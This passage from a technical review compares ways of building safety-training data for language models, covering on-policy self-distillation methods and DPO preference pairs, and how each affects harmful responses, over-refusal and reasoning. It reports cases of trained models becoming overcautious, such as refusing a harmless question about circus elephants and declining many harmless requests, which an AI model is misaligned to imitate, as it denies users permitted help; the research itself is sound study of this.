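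A control experiment makes this less clear. When Wu and colleagues left out a random quarter of the tokens instead, the loss was only 8.6%, and when they left out the least surprising quarter, it was 7.9%. Both runs kept most of the surprising tokens, so if those tokens were the whole cause, most of the damage should have remained. They seem to account for only the last eight or nine points, with the rest due to something else about training on the full text.

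One possible cause of the lost capability is the size of the weight updates. Training Llama 3 8B on human solutions moved the added weights about 32 times as far as training on the same solutions without the surprising tokens. When Wu and colleagues trained on the full solutions but used standard techniques to hold the updates to a similar size, scores on other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11.2%, compared with a rise of 1.9% without the surprising tokens. Unfamiliar text therefore appears to do some harm beyond making the updates larger. A much lower learning rate cut the drop in scores from 34.7% to 1.6%.

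Fu and colleagues checked how much it matters who writes the responses in safety data. Lee and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights, which tends to limit damage to capability. Fu and colleagues updated all the weights, using SafeChain's prompts with either the original teacher's responses or ThinkSafe's self-generated ones. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

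| Student | Before safety training | Teacher-written (SafeChain) | Self-generated (ThinkSafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 |
| Average | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 |

Self-generated data preserved more reasoning ability than the teacher's data in three students and less in two. On average, students lost 3.5 points with self-generated data and 4.5 with the teacher's. If unfamiliar text were the main cause of the safety tax, the loss from self-generated data should have been much smaller. Self-generated data did make the students far safer than the teacher's data did. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to training on fixed text.

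The gap between training data and model probably causes some of the loss in capability, but its effect depends heavily on how intensive the training is. Unfamiliar text did great damage when all of the weights were trained at a high learning rate, but almost none in small amounts or with gentler settings. Repetition also seems to do harm that KL divergence and perplexity don't capture.

Safety training also can't avoid unfamiliar text altogether. Leaving out surprising tokens works for programming data, where the model can already solve many of the problems. But if a model usually complies with a harmful request, the tokens that begin a refusal are surprising, and leaving them out would remove what the training is meant to teach. These tokens make up the unavoidable term in the identity, and a student has to learn them whoever writes the rest of the response.

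## Training on responses sampled as the model changes

A student has to learn the tokens that begin a refusal, but it doesn't have to learn them from an older copy's responses. ThinkSafe's refusals, for example, come from a frozen copy of the student and stay fixed while the student changes. By the third pass over the data, the student may already refuse a request reliably, but the loss still pushes it toward the frozen copy's exact wording.

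Fixed refusals also all begin as refusals, so a student trained on them gets no practice at stopping after a bad start. The student from the PIN example might still sometimes open with "Sure, here's" after training, and none of the refusals it trained on began that way. On-policy training gives it practice at stopping because the training text includes the student's current mistakes.

### How on-policy self-distillation works

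The student answers a request x with no special instruction, and a frozen copy of it, the teacher, scores the answer token by token with a hidden instruction c in view. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The loss for one request is

L = E[ Σ D( p₀(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ].

Here p is the current student, p₀ is the frozen copy, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before position t. The sum runs over the positions in the response, and E is the average over responses that the current student samples.

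The table shows the student's bad answer to the PIN request token by token. The numbers are invented, and each position has only two possible tokens.

| Text so far | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | KL divergence, teacher first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | "Sure" 0.80, "I" 0.20 | "Sure" 0.10, "I" 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Sure | comma 0.98, "!" 0.02 | comma 0.98, "!" 0.02 | 0 |
| Sure, | "here's" 0.95, "but" 0.05 | "here's" 0.50, "but" 0.50 | 0.83 |
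| Sure, here's | "a" 0.70, "the" 0.30 | "a" 0.65, "the" 0.35 | 0.01 |

The student gets a strong correction at the first token and another after "Sure,", where it learns that it can still refuse. It gets no correction for the comma, because the two models' predictions match. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed refusal would have trained the student on every token, including punctuation. The last row shows a weakness of the method. Once the response has begun to comply, the teacher also becomes more likely to comply, and the correction nearly disappears.

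### Forward and reverse KL

The loss above uses forward KL, but it could use reverse KL instead, and the choice affects which faults training corrects. Suppose the teacher opens with "I" half the time, with "Sorry" 49.9% of the time and with "Sure" 0.1% of the time. Compare two students:

| Student | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in one way | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
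| Refuses in both ways but often complies | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Forward KL favors the second student, which can produce every response the teacher might give but complies a fifth of the time. Reverse KL favors the first, which gives less varied responses but almost never one the teacher avoids. *PolicyAlign* uses reverse KL for this reason.

Experiments support this less clearly. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mixture of the two. Harmful responses averaged 11.8% with forward KL, 13.6% with reverse KL and 15.4% with the mixture, while over-refusal fell from 10.3% to 8.5% to 6.4%. They chose the mixture because users notice needless refusals most. Liu and colleagues also compared several objectives and found that forward KL gave the best safety and reasoning. The student starts close to the teacher at most positions, so the extreme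 cases in the table are probably rare. The hidden instruction seems to matter more than the direction of the divergence.

### OPSA and the choice of hidden instruction

Fu and colleagues call their version OPSA. They first measured where the hidden instruction makes a difference by taking 500 of the untrained Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful prompts and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction. The gap was largest in the first ten tokens and had mostly faded after thirty. It was also concentrated on particular words, especially openers such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and on formatting such as "Title".

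OPSA closed more of this gap than ThinkSafe training, which left much of it. The comparison somewhat favors OPSA, because OPSA trains the student to match this same teacher. Still, the measurements support the idea that a refusal depends on a few early tokens.

A hidden instruction is only useful if it changes what the teacher would do. To choose one, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates that varied in strength, length, framing, detail and requested refusal style. They scored each candidate by its *teacher flip rate*, which can be measured without any training. This is the share of harmful requests that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. For example, if the model answers 80 of 100 requests unsafely and the instruction makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%.

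The winning instruction reads "Your only allowed action is to refuse" and forbids partial help, safer versions and academic discussion. The weakest of the three instructions tested in training asks the model to "refuse silently". The table compares these two after short training runs with 96 harmful prompts.

| Student | Instruction | Flip rate, % | Harmful responses on HarmBench, % | Refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, % |
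|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Weak | 11.0 | 73.0 | 0.3 |
| | Strong | 77.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Weak | 19.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| | Strong | 66.3 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Weak | 9.0 | 75.8 | 4.1 |
| | Strong | 54.3 | 34.7 | 16.5 |

A higher flip rate went with fewer harmful responses in every student. Over-refusal rose correspondingly in Fu and colleagues' detailed results (last column), although they write that it did not. The figures varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Even the best instruction flipped only about half of the requests for the R1-distilled student, which ended up much less safe than the others.

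### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained every student for three passes over all 40,000 SafeChain prompts, updating all the weights. On harmless prompts, OPSA's teacher received an instruction to answer directly without disclaimers. The table shows percentages, with harmful responses averaged over three tests, over-refusal over two, and reasoning accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

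| Student | Harmful responses, ThinkSafe | Harmful responses, OPSA | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, OPSA | Reasoning before training | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
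| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues combine harmful responses and over-refusal into one safety score. OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on both safety and reasoning for all five students, by an average of 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 on reasoning. Compared with the models before this training, ThinkSafe lowered reasoning by 3.5 points and OPSA lowered it by 0.4.

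Some results differ from the averages. OPSA's Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses slightly more often than ThinkSafe's, though both rates are tiny. Its Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe. Two students did worse with OPSA on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. Two of the five reasoning tests, GPQA and HumanEval, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the average reasoning gain. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and each student attempted them once. OPSA gained only about one point on the two mathematics tests.

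With a tenth of the prompts, OPSA's safety score was still 8.3 points above ThinkSafe's on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 points above on the small R1-distilled student. Its lead was narrower under jailbreak attacks, and ThinkSafe scored higher under some of them.

Fu and colleagues credit on-policy training for these gains, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate its effect because the two methods differ in other ways. OPSA's student learns from the teacher's probabilities, while ThinkSafe's learns from text alone. OPSA also uses the helpful instruction on harmless prompts, which might explain its lower over-refusal in four students. Fu and colleagues also measured flip rates on HarmBench, one of the safety tests.

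When Lee and colleagues ran on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B with their own milder refusal instruction, its gains over ThinkSafe were much smaller. The KL variant of ThinkSafe, which trains on fixed text, did about as well. So a good part of OPSA's advantage may come from its instruction and richer training signal, and it is unclear how much fresh sampling adds.

Reasoning results were also less favorable in an outside test. When Liu and colleagues trained three models with the released OPSA code, average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and programming fell by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Qwen3-1.7B, which had gained slightly in the original experiment, lost the most. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they used the official settings, and a small loss on harder programming problems is plausible.

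### A constitution can make the teacher too cautious

OPSA's hidden text is a short instruction to refuse, used only on harmful requests. A written constitution seems like better guidance for the teacher, since it can explain when to help. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes images as well as text. They gave the teacher a safety constitution and trained the student with reverse KL on 9,000 safety and general examples.

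The student became much safer. Its score on VLSBench, a test of hazards in images, rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But it also became far less helpful. On BeaverTails-V, a set of safety questions about images, judges preferred its answers to the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Its responses were also shorter and more alike. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why they are abusive. The student said it couldn't help, condemned the practice in general terms and offered to suggest reputable resources.

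Wen and colleagues traced the change to the teacher, which was the original model with the constitution in its prompt. The prompt made its answers shorter, more cautious and less varied, and reverse KL then made the student concentrate on that narrow set. Copying from the constitution doesn't explain the change, because the overlap in words between it and the student's answers was at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain kept helpfulness at 45.9%, but the safety win rate on the same questions stayed at about 50%, no better than before training.

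They also offer a geometric explanation. Each response has two coordinates, one for expressiveness and one for risk, along directions whose inner product is ρ. The constitution adds a penalty of strength k when risk exceeds a limit by e. A step that reduces this penalty changes the expressiveness coordinate by about ρke/(1 − ρ²), which is a loss if ρ is negative. But the step is at right angles to the expressiveness direction, so the loss appears only if expressiveness is measured by the coordinate and not by the distance moved along that direction. The model is therefore more useful as an illustration of the finding than as an explanation.

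Wen and colleagues' fix, called COPSD, fine-tunes the teacher before distillation on two kinds of data. The first pairs the constitution with the original model's own responses to ordinary questions, so that the teacher learns to keep its usual style when the constitution is in its context. The second consists of safe responses from much stronger models, rewritten by the original model and sampled to match its usual response lengths. The student then learns from this teacher on the student's own responses, as before.

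The repaired method beat the original model on safety 77.8% of the time and on helpfulness 81.3%. Some of the helpfulness gain presumably comes from the stronger models' answers, which plain self-distillation doesn't use. The score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell only from 74.8% to 72.7%.

When Wen and colleagues left the self-generated responses out of the teacher's data, safety was about the same but the MathVista score fell to 64.6%. This is good evidence for self-generated data, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same. It also means that a student can lose ability because its teacher has drifted from it, even when the student writes every response it trains on. Fine-tuning the teacher for five passes instead of two also did harm, and the resulting students had a safety win rate of only 55.7%.

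Fu and colleagues might not have detected a similar loss in OPSA. They measured whether students refused harmless requests, but not how useful the answers and refusals were. Their chosen instruction also explicitly forbids offering a safer alternative.

### Training on about 2% of the tokens

Liu and colleagues studied which of the teacher's corrections are useful. Their method, EOPSA, modifies on-policy self-distillation by shortening the responses and discarding most of the tokens.

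The responses are shortened because the teacher can fail to steer a longer one toward safety. Liu and colleagues had the student write the first l tokens of an answer to a harmful request, then had the teacher, with its hidden instruction, write the rest. The share of these combined answers that were safe, called the *teacher rescue rate*, dropped steeply as the student's part grew longer, because the teacher is the same model as the student and tends to continue the text it is given. When the student's part is too long, the teacher's probabilities no longer favor a refusal, and training on them is useless or harmful.

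Very short responses aren't ideal either. In the reverse experiment, the student was more likely to stay safe after a longer safe beginning written by the teacher. EOPSA therefore sets the response limit to the longest of 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens at which the rescue rate is at least 75%, and checks again every 50 steps. In one run the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 after 50 steps because the student's beginnings had become safer and easier to rescue.

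Some tokens are discarded because the hidden instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the KL divergence between student and teacher. Of those tokens, 71% had no obvious connection to safety. The teacher might prefer "handle" where the student prefers "approach", or give the same word a different probability. A student that learns these preferences changes how it writes for no benefit.

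EOPSA compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each position and keeps the position only if the pair fits one of three categories:

- a turn toward refusal, such as "The" becoming "But";
- a change from doing the task to judging it, such as "make" becoming "check";
- a word about risk or refusal, such as "illegal".

Before training, GPT-4o sorts example pairs to build word lists for each model family, so the check during training is a quick lookup. On 600 held-out pairs, the lists matched human annotators' judgments of safety relevance 95.1% of the time. In one example, a user frames a hateful request as a thought experiment, and EOPSA trains on only eight of the first 128 tokens.

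The table shows the effect of each change on Qwen3-1.7B. Safety is the average percentage, across four tests, of harmful requests that the model handled safely.

| Version | Safety, % | Over-refusal, % | Reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 |
| All tokens, full responses | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 |
| All tokens, adjustable length | 86.1 | 6.8 | 60.5 |
| Selected tokens, full responses | 89.2 | 7.4 | 61.2 |
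| Selected tokens, adjustable length | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 |

Selecting tokens improved safety more than limiting the length did. The reasoning gains were about a point, small compared with the variation between runs. The full method trained on about seven tokens per response, compared with about 650 for ordinary self-distillation. On three students, it was 1.4 to 2.7 points safer than OPSA and scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on reasoning, although the R1-distilled student refused harmless requests slightly more often. On the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, it raised safety to over 99% and lowered reasoning scores by about half a point or less.

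The tokens that EOPSA discards also improve safety, though much less efficiently than the ones it selects. Liu and colleagues also trained on one category of token at a time. Training only on positions where both models favored the same word, which EOPSA discards, raised safety from 54.4% to 79.3%. Training only on changes from doing the task to judging it raised safety to 89.3% with a tiny fraction of the tokens.

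Another test limited responses to 128 tokens, trained on 2% of the tokens, and varied only how EOPSA chose them. Random choice gave a safety average of 80.4%, choosing the largest divergences gave 85.3%, and choosing by category gave 90.0%. Training on all the tokens gave 84.2%. A random 2% did nearly as well as the full set, which suggests that much of the signal in ordinary training is redundant.

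### Should the teacher change too?

A student can become safer than its frozen teacher, as Liu and colleagues' students did by the end of training. They tried replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps, without shortening responses or selecting tokens. Qwen3-1.7B's safety average rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but its reasoning average fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. The frozen copy evidently also serves as an anchor. Each replacement moves it, and any changes in style from the previous round become part of the next target.

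*PolicyAlign* takes a gentler approach, using a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher and keeping 99% of the old average at each update. If the teacher updates once per training step, the original weights still make up about 60% of it after 50 steps, the length of most runs. There was no comparable loss of reasoning, although the models were ordinary chat models and the tests didn't involve very long reasoning.

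The method starts from a written safety policy and needs no example responses at all. A strong model such as GPT-5.4 writes requests that would violate the policy. The current student answers each request without the policy, and the teacher answers it with the policy. The trainers then compute

s = (average log-probability of the student's answer) − (average log-probability of the teacher's answer),

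using the student's probabilities for both. They keep the requests with the highest scores, which are those where the student finds the policy-guided answer least natural. A designer of fixed data would avoid such answers, because training on surprising text can damage other abilities. Here they only help to choose the requests, and the student trains on its own responses.

Selecting requests this way raised the share of WildJailbreak attacks that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct resisted to 87.6%, from 74.1% with randomly chosen requests. The model answered harmless requests at about the same rate in both cases.

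The researchers also fine-tuned the same model on safe demonstrations that the stronger model had written. In the table, attack success is an average over four tests.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Attack success, % | Harmless XSTest requests answered, % | MATH500, % | MMLU-Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 94.4 | 53.4 | 51.7 |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3 | 85.2 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
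| Fine-tuning on the stronger model's demonstrations | 8.0 | 81.6 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 54.2 | 51.3 |

The two training methods produced about equally safe models, but fine-tuning on the demonstrations lowered the score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 13 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of this drop came from the outside author and how much from training on fixed text. Training on a fixed set of the student's own policy-guided answers would have separated the two effects. The trained student was much safer than the original model with the policy in its prompt, perhaps partly because the teacher improved during training.

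The same pattern held for policies about medicine, law and finance. In finance, the model answered 99.9% of harmless requests before fine-tuning, 85.6% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 99.3% after PolicyAlign.

### Long reasoning and variety

Most of these experiments use reasoning problems that don't need very long answers. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models by self-distillation, with extra information such as a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% in relative terms. The drop was largest when the models had room for long reasoning, and it grew with the amount of information hidden from the student.

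The hidden information seems to have been the cause. Distillation from a larger teacher improved the models when the teacher lacked this information, and adding it reversed the gains. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that can see the solution has no reason to check its work, so it gives low probability to words that begin a reconsideration. Consistent with this, the trained models verified, backtracked and hedged less often.

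This evidence comes from mathematics training and may not transfer directly to safety. A refusal instruction is short, and it often makes the teacher favor words such as "But" and "Wait", the opposite of the effect in mathematics. Still, safety researchers could easily miss such a loss. For example, Fu and colleagues limited each answer in their reasoning tests to 4,096 tokens and used no competition problems as hard as those in the mathematics work.

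*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds that self-distillation can also make a model's answers less varied when the teacher sees a correct sample answer. The student's first attempt was as good as expected, but further attempts added little because they resembled the first. Self-distillation favors answers that resemble the sample, which is usually of a kind the model already tended to produce. Ideal reinforcement learning would keep the original proportions among equally correct answers. The trained models failed on new tasks that needed a range of strategies.

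The original proportions matter in safety training too, because a hidden instruction that changes them, as ThinkSafe's does, adds an avoidable gap. On-policy self-distillation has this gap no matter how recently the student wrote the text. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the gap can be large when the hidden text is a long list of cautions.

### Cost

On-policy training is slower because the student has to write new responses throughout, a second model has to read them, and the software has to keep passing updated weights to the part that generates text. Lee and colleagues needed 37.2 hours to train Qwen3-0.6B this way on two high-end GPUs, compared with 3.05 hours for ThinkSafe.

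Much of that time depends on how many responses the student writes. Three passes over SafeChain's 40,000 prompts require about 120,000 responses. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 32 responses, or 6,400 in all. *PolicyAlign* used the same number in its general safety runs, with a limit of 512 tokens each. For Qwen3-1.7B, generating responses took Liu and colleagues 0.28 hours with adjustable lengths and 0.42 hours with a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens. Compared with ordinary self-distillation on the same amount of data, EOPSA cut generation time by 49% and training time by 28%.

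Other designs still require a lot of compute. Wen and colleagues used roughly 440 GPU-hours to train one small model, with eight GPUs running for three hours to prepare the teacher and sixteen for about 26 hours to train the student. Half of the sixteen ran the models that score responses. Their method also needed answers from much stronger models, which plain self-distillation does not.

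## Choosing responses for preference pairs

Preference training needs a chosen and a rejected response to each request, so developers must decide where both responses come from. How much the responses differ from each other and from the student's own writing also matters.

### How direct preference optimization uses a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

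Here x is the request, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. As in on-policy self-distillation, p is the current student and p₀ its frozen copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the student move further from the frozen copy.

At the start of training, p and p₀ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 30. With β = 0.1, the input to σ is 4 and the loss is 0.02.

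The formula has no term for safety or quality. The student can lower the loss through any feature that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and it can end up using that feature more than the chosen responses do. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model whose answers initially averaged 5.9 bold headings. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned the direction of the difference and continued past three. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses barely changed the initial average.

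A theorem in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) helps explain the overshoot. It covers the case in which the chosen responses come from the student and the rejected ones from another source, r. Rearranged, it says that ideal DPO training ends at

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · ( p₀(y) / r(y) )^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. Suppose the student gives one response twice as often as the other source does, and both give a second response equally often. The probability of the first response relative to the second then increases by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of this limit, but it can still greatly amplify a small difference between the sources.

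Quality still matters, though researchers disagree about how much. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen response only had to be about as good as the student's own. Beyond that, performance improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models gained about as much from pairs written by two weak models as from verified DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

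The difference between preferred and rejected responses can favor less safe behavior. In one of Geng and colleagues' datasets, the preferred responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The larger model was more capable but resisted only 57.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 71.1% for the smaller one. After training on these pairs, the student's resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, although it refused plain harmful requests as often as before. The prompts were general, so few pairs would have taught anything useful about safety.

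### The *More is Less* experiments

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly compared sources of preference pairs for safety. They used six students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They gave each student supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

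Three of the arrangements always used an outside response as the chosen one and the student's own response as the rejected one. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst from a set of candidates. The last used SafeRLHF's original pairs, which other models had written and people had labeled.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the students on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. They also report a simpler measure based on whether a response contains standard refusal phrases. The table shows their results averaged over the six students.

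| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, GPT-4o judge, % | Range across students, % | Attack success, keyword judge, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's human-chosen response | Student's | 56.5 | 31–69 | 85.7 |
| Larger open model's | Student's | 54.8 | 33–69 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 53.8 | 30–66 | 77.3 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28.3 | 3–45 | 63.2 |
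| SafeRLHF's human-chosen response | SafeRLHF's rejected response | 25.7 | 4–41 | 73.7 |
| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2 | 4–39 | 36.3 |
| Best of the student's own | Worst of the student's own | 14.3 | 1–29 | 54.2 |

As judged by GPT-4o, pairs written entirely by the student produced the safest model in all six cases. Pairing an outside response with one of the student's own produced the least safe models, and it made little difference whether the outside response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset. A second run with prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, gave the same overall pattern.

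General ability hardly depended on the source of the responses. For each student, average scores on five standard tests differed by at most two points between arrangements. But Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this after training on a separate set of general prompts, so the result doesn't show how the safety pairs affected capability. Differences on individual tests were sometimes larger. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, one Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 43% with its own pairs, but it scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA.

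### Learning to sound like GPT-4o

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor safety results to a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were chosen over the student's, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the chosen and rejected responses in self-generated pairs overlapped.

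They argue that the student learned surface features of GPT-4o's writing instead of what made its responses safe. Across all the students and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier found the chosen and rejected responses moderately hard to tell apart. When the two were nearly indistinguishable, the pairs probably carried too little information about safety.

A small example shows how the shortcut could win. Suppose GPT-4o organizes 90% of its responses under neat headings and the student does so in 10%. Suppose also that 98% of GPT-4o's responses to harmful requests are safe, compared with 60% of the student's. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that if one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, a single yes-or-no feature identifies the chosen response with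 accuracy

½ + ½ |p⁺ − p⁻|,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the rates at which the two models' responses have the feature. Headings therefore identify the chosen response 90% of the time, and safety only 69%. Now suppose that the student writes two responses and a reward model chooses a safe one over an unsafe one, or picks at random if they are equally safe. One response is safe and the other unsafe in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of pairs, and guessing is right in half of the rest.

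| Pair | Accuracy of guessing by headings, % | Accuracy of guessing by safety, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response over the student's | 90 | 69 |
| Safer of two student responses | 50 | 74 |

In the first row, the student can lower its loss most easily by adding headings. When a user then asks for a text message to get a grandmother's PIN, the student might write the message under a heading. In the second row, headings don't help, so the student has to learn from the difference in safety.

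Curci and colleagues tested this mechanism on mathematics, coding and instruction-following data. A classifier using only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, distinguished between the responses of two fixed models with an AUROC of 83% for one pair and 100% for another (chance is 50%). The features excluded length, so the result did not depend on one model writing longer answers.

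The shortcut also seemed to matter for the trained model. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four tests when trained on judged responses from many models, but lost 0.1 when trained on pairs from two fixed models. Responses from nine models without a judge helped three of four student models, though much less than judged data did. This contradicts the finding of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs from just two small models had matched a judged dataset. Neither group tested a fix for safety.

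Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether length, formatting or relevance explained their result. Attack success was 51% when human-chosen responses were paired with the student's. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, these differences are within the margin of error. If the student did learn a shortcut, it wasn't simply length, formatting or relevance.

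### Other explanations

Wrong labels may also have hurt the results. In the three worst arrangements, the student's response was always labeled as rejected, even if it was a good refusal. The students had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so many of their responses probably were good refusals, and DPO would have made those less likely. In the example above, 60% of the rejected responses are safe.

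Attack success was 25.7% with the dataset's own pairs, in which other models wrote both responses, so text from other models isn't harmful in itself. Attack success rose to 56.5% when Wang, Chen and colleagues kept the chosen responses but replaced the rejected ones with the student's. The replacement made the two responses less alike and also removed the human check on which was better, so either could explain the increase.

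The reward model further complicates the comparison, because even in the best arrangement, where the student wrote all the text, this outside model judged which response was safer. The fairest test of who should write the responses is therefore between the student's own pairs and those from the pool of 11 models, since the reward model ranked both. The gap is only eight points, 14.3% against 22.2%. Under the keyword judge, the pool does as well as or better than self-generated pairs for every student.

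The keyword judge is crude because a response can be harmless without containing a standard refusal phrase. GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong. In one published example, a student model was asked to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. It described what the script should do but wrote no code, and GPT-4o gave the response the maximum score for harm. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the AdvBench requests jailbreaks, but this one is a plain request. They also didn't test over-refusal, so the safest students may have refused many harmless requests. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the students had much less safety training than a current chat model.

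### Replications and contrary results

Later work supports self-generated pairs, but with smaller gains. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 responses to each prompt from the student. One model scored them for helpfulness and another for harm. The chosen response combined low harm with high helpfulness, and the rejected one was usually the most harmful. They compared these pairs with SafeRLHF's ready-made pairs. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench after DPO.

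| Student | SafeRLHF's pairs | Student's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 66.3 | 58.1 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 7.6 | 3.5 |

Alpaca improved the most, but the ready-made pairs also came from Alpaca-7B, so its gain is probably due more to choosing the best and worst of 50 samples than to which model wrote them. Mistral had no room left to improve.

The developers of Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model, similarly had the model write its own refusals for the chosen side, using a system message that told it to refuse. They had also considered a collection of human-written refusals, such as "I cannot answer this question for now". According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the model's own refusals had low perplexity under the model, and training on them taught it to refuse unsafe requests without making it refuse harmless ones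 more often.

Self-generated pairs can also fail to teach a model to refuse. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe training an earlier version of their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model on its own refusals paired with its own harmful answers. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

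The training figures suggest why. With β = 0.1, the average reward for the chosen responses was 0.85, so the refusals had become roughly e^8.5, or 4,900, times more probable. A refusal that starts with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about five in a million after that increase. DPO had changed the probabilities of particular responses without changing how the model usually began its responses. Two attempts with pairs from outside sources also failed, but supervised fine-tuning on refusals worked.

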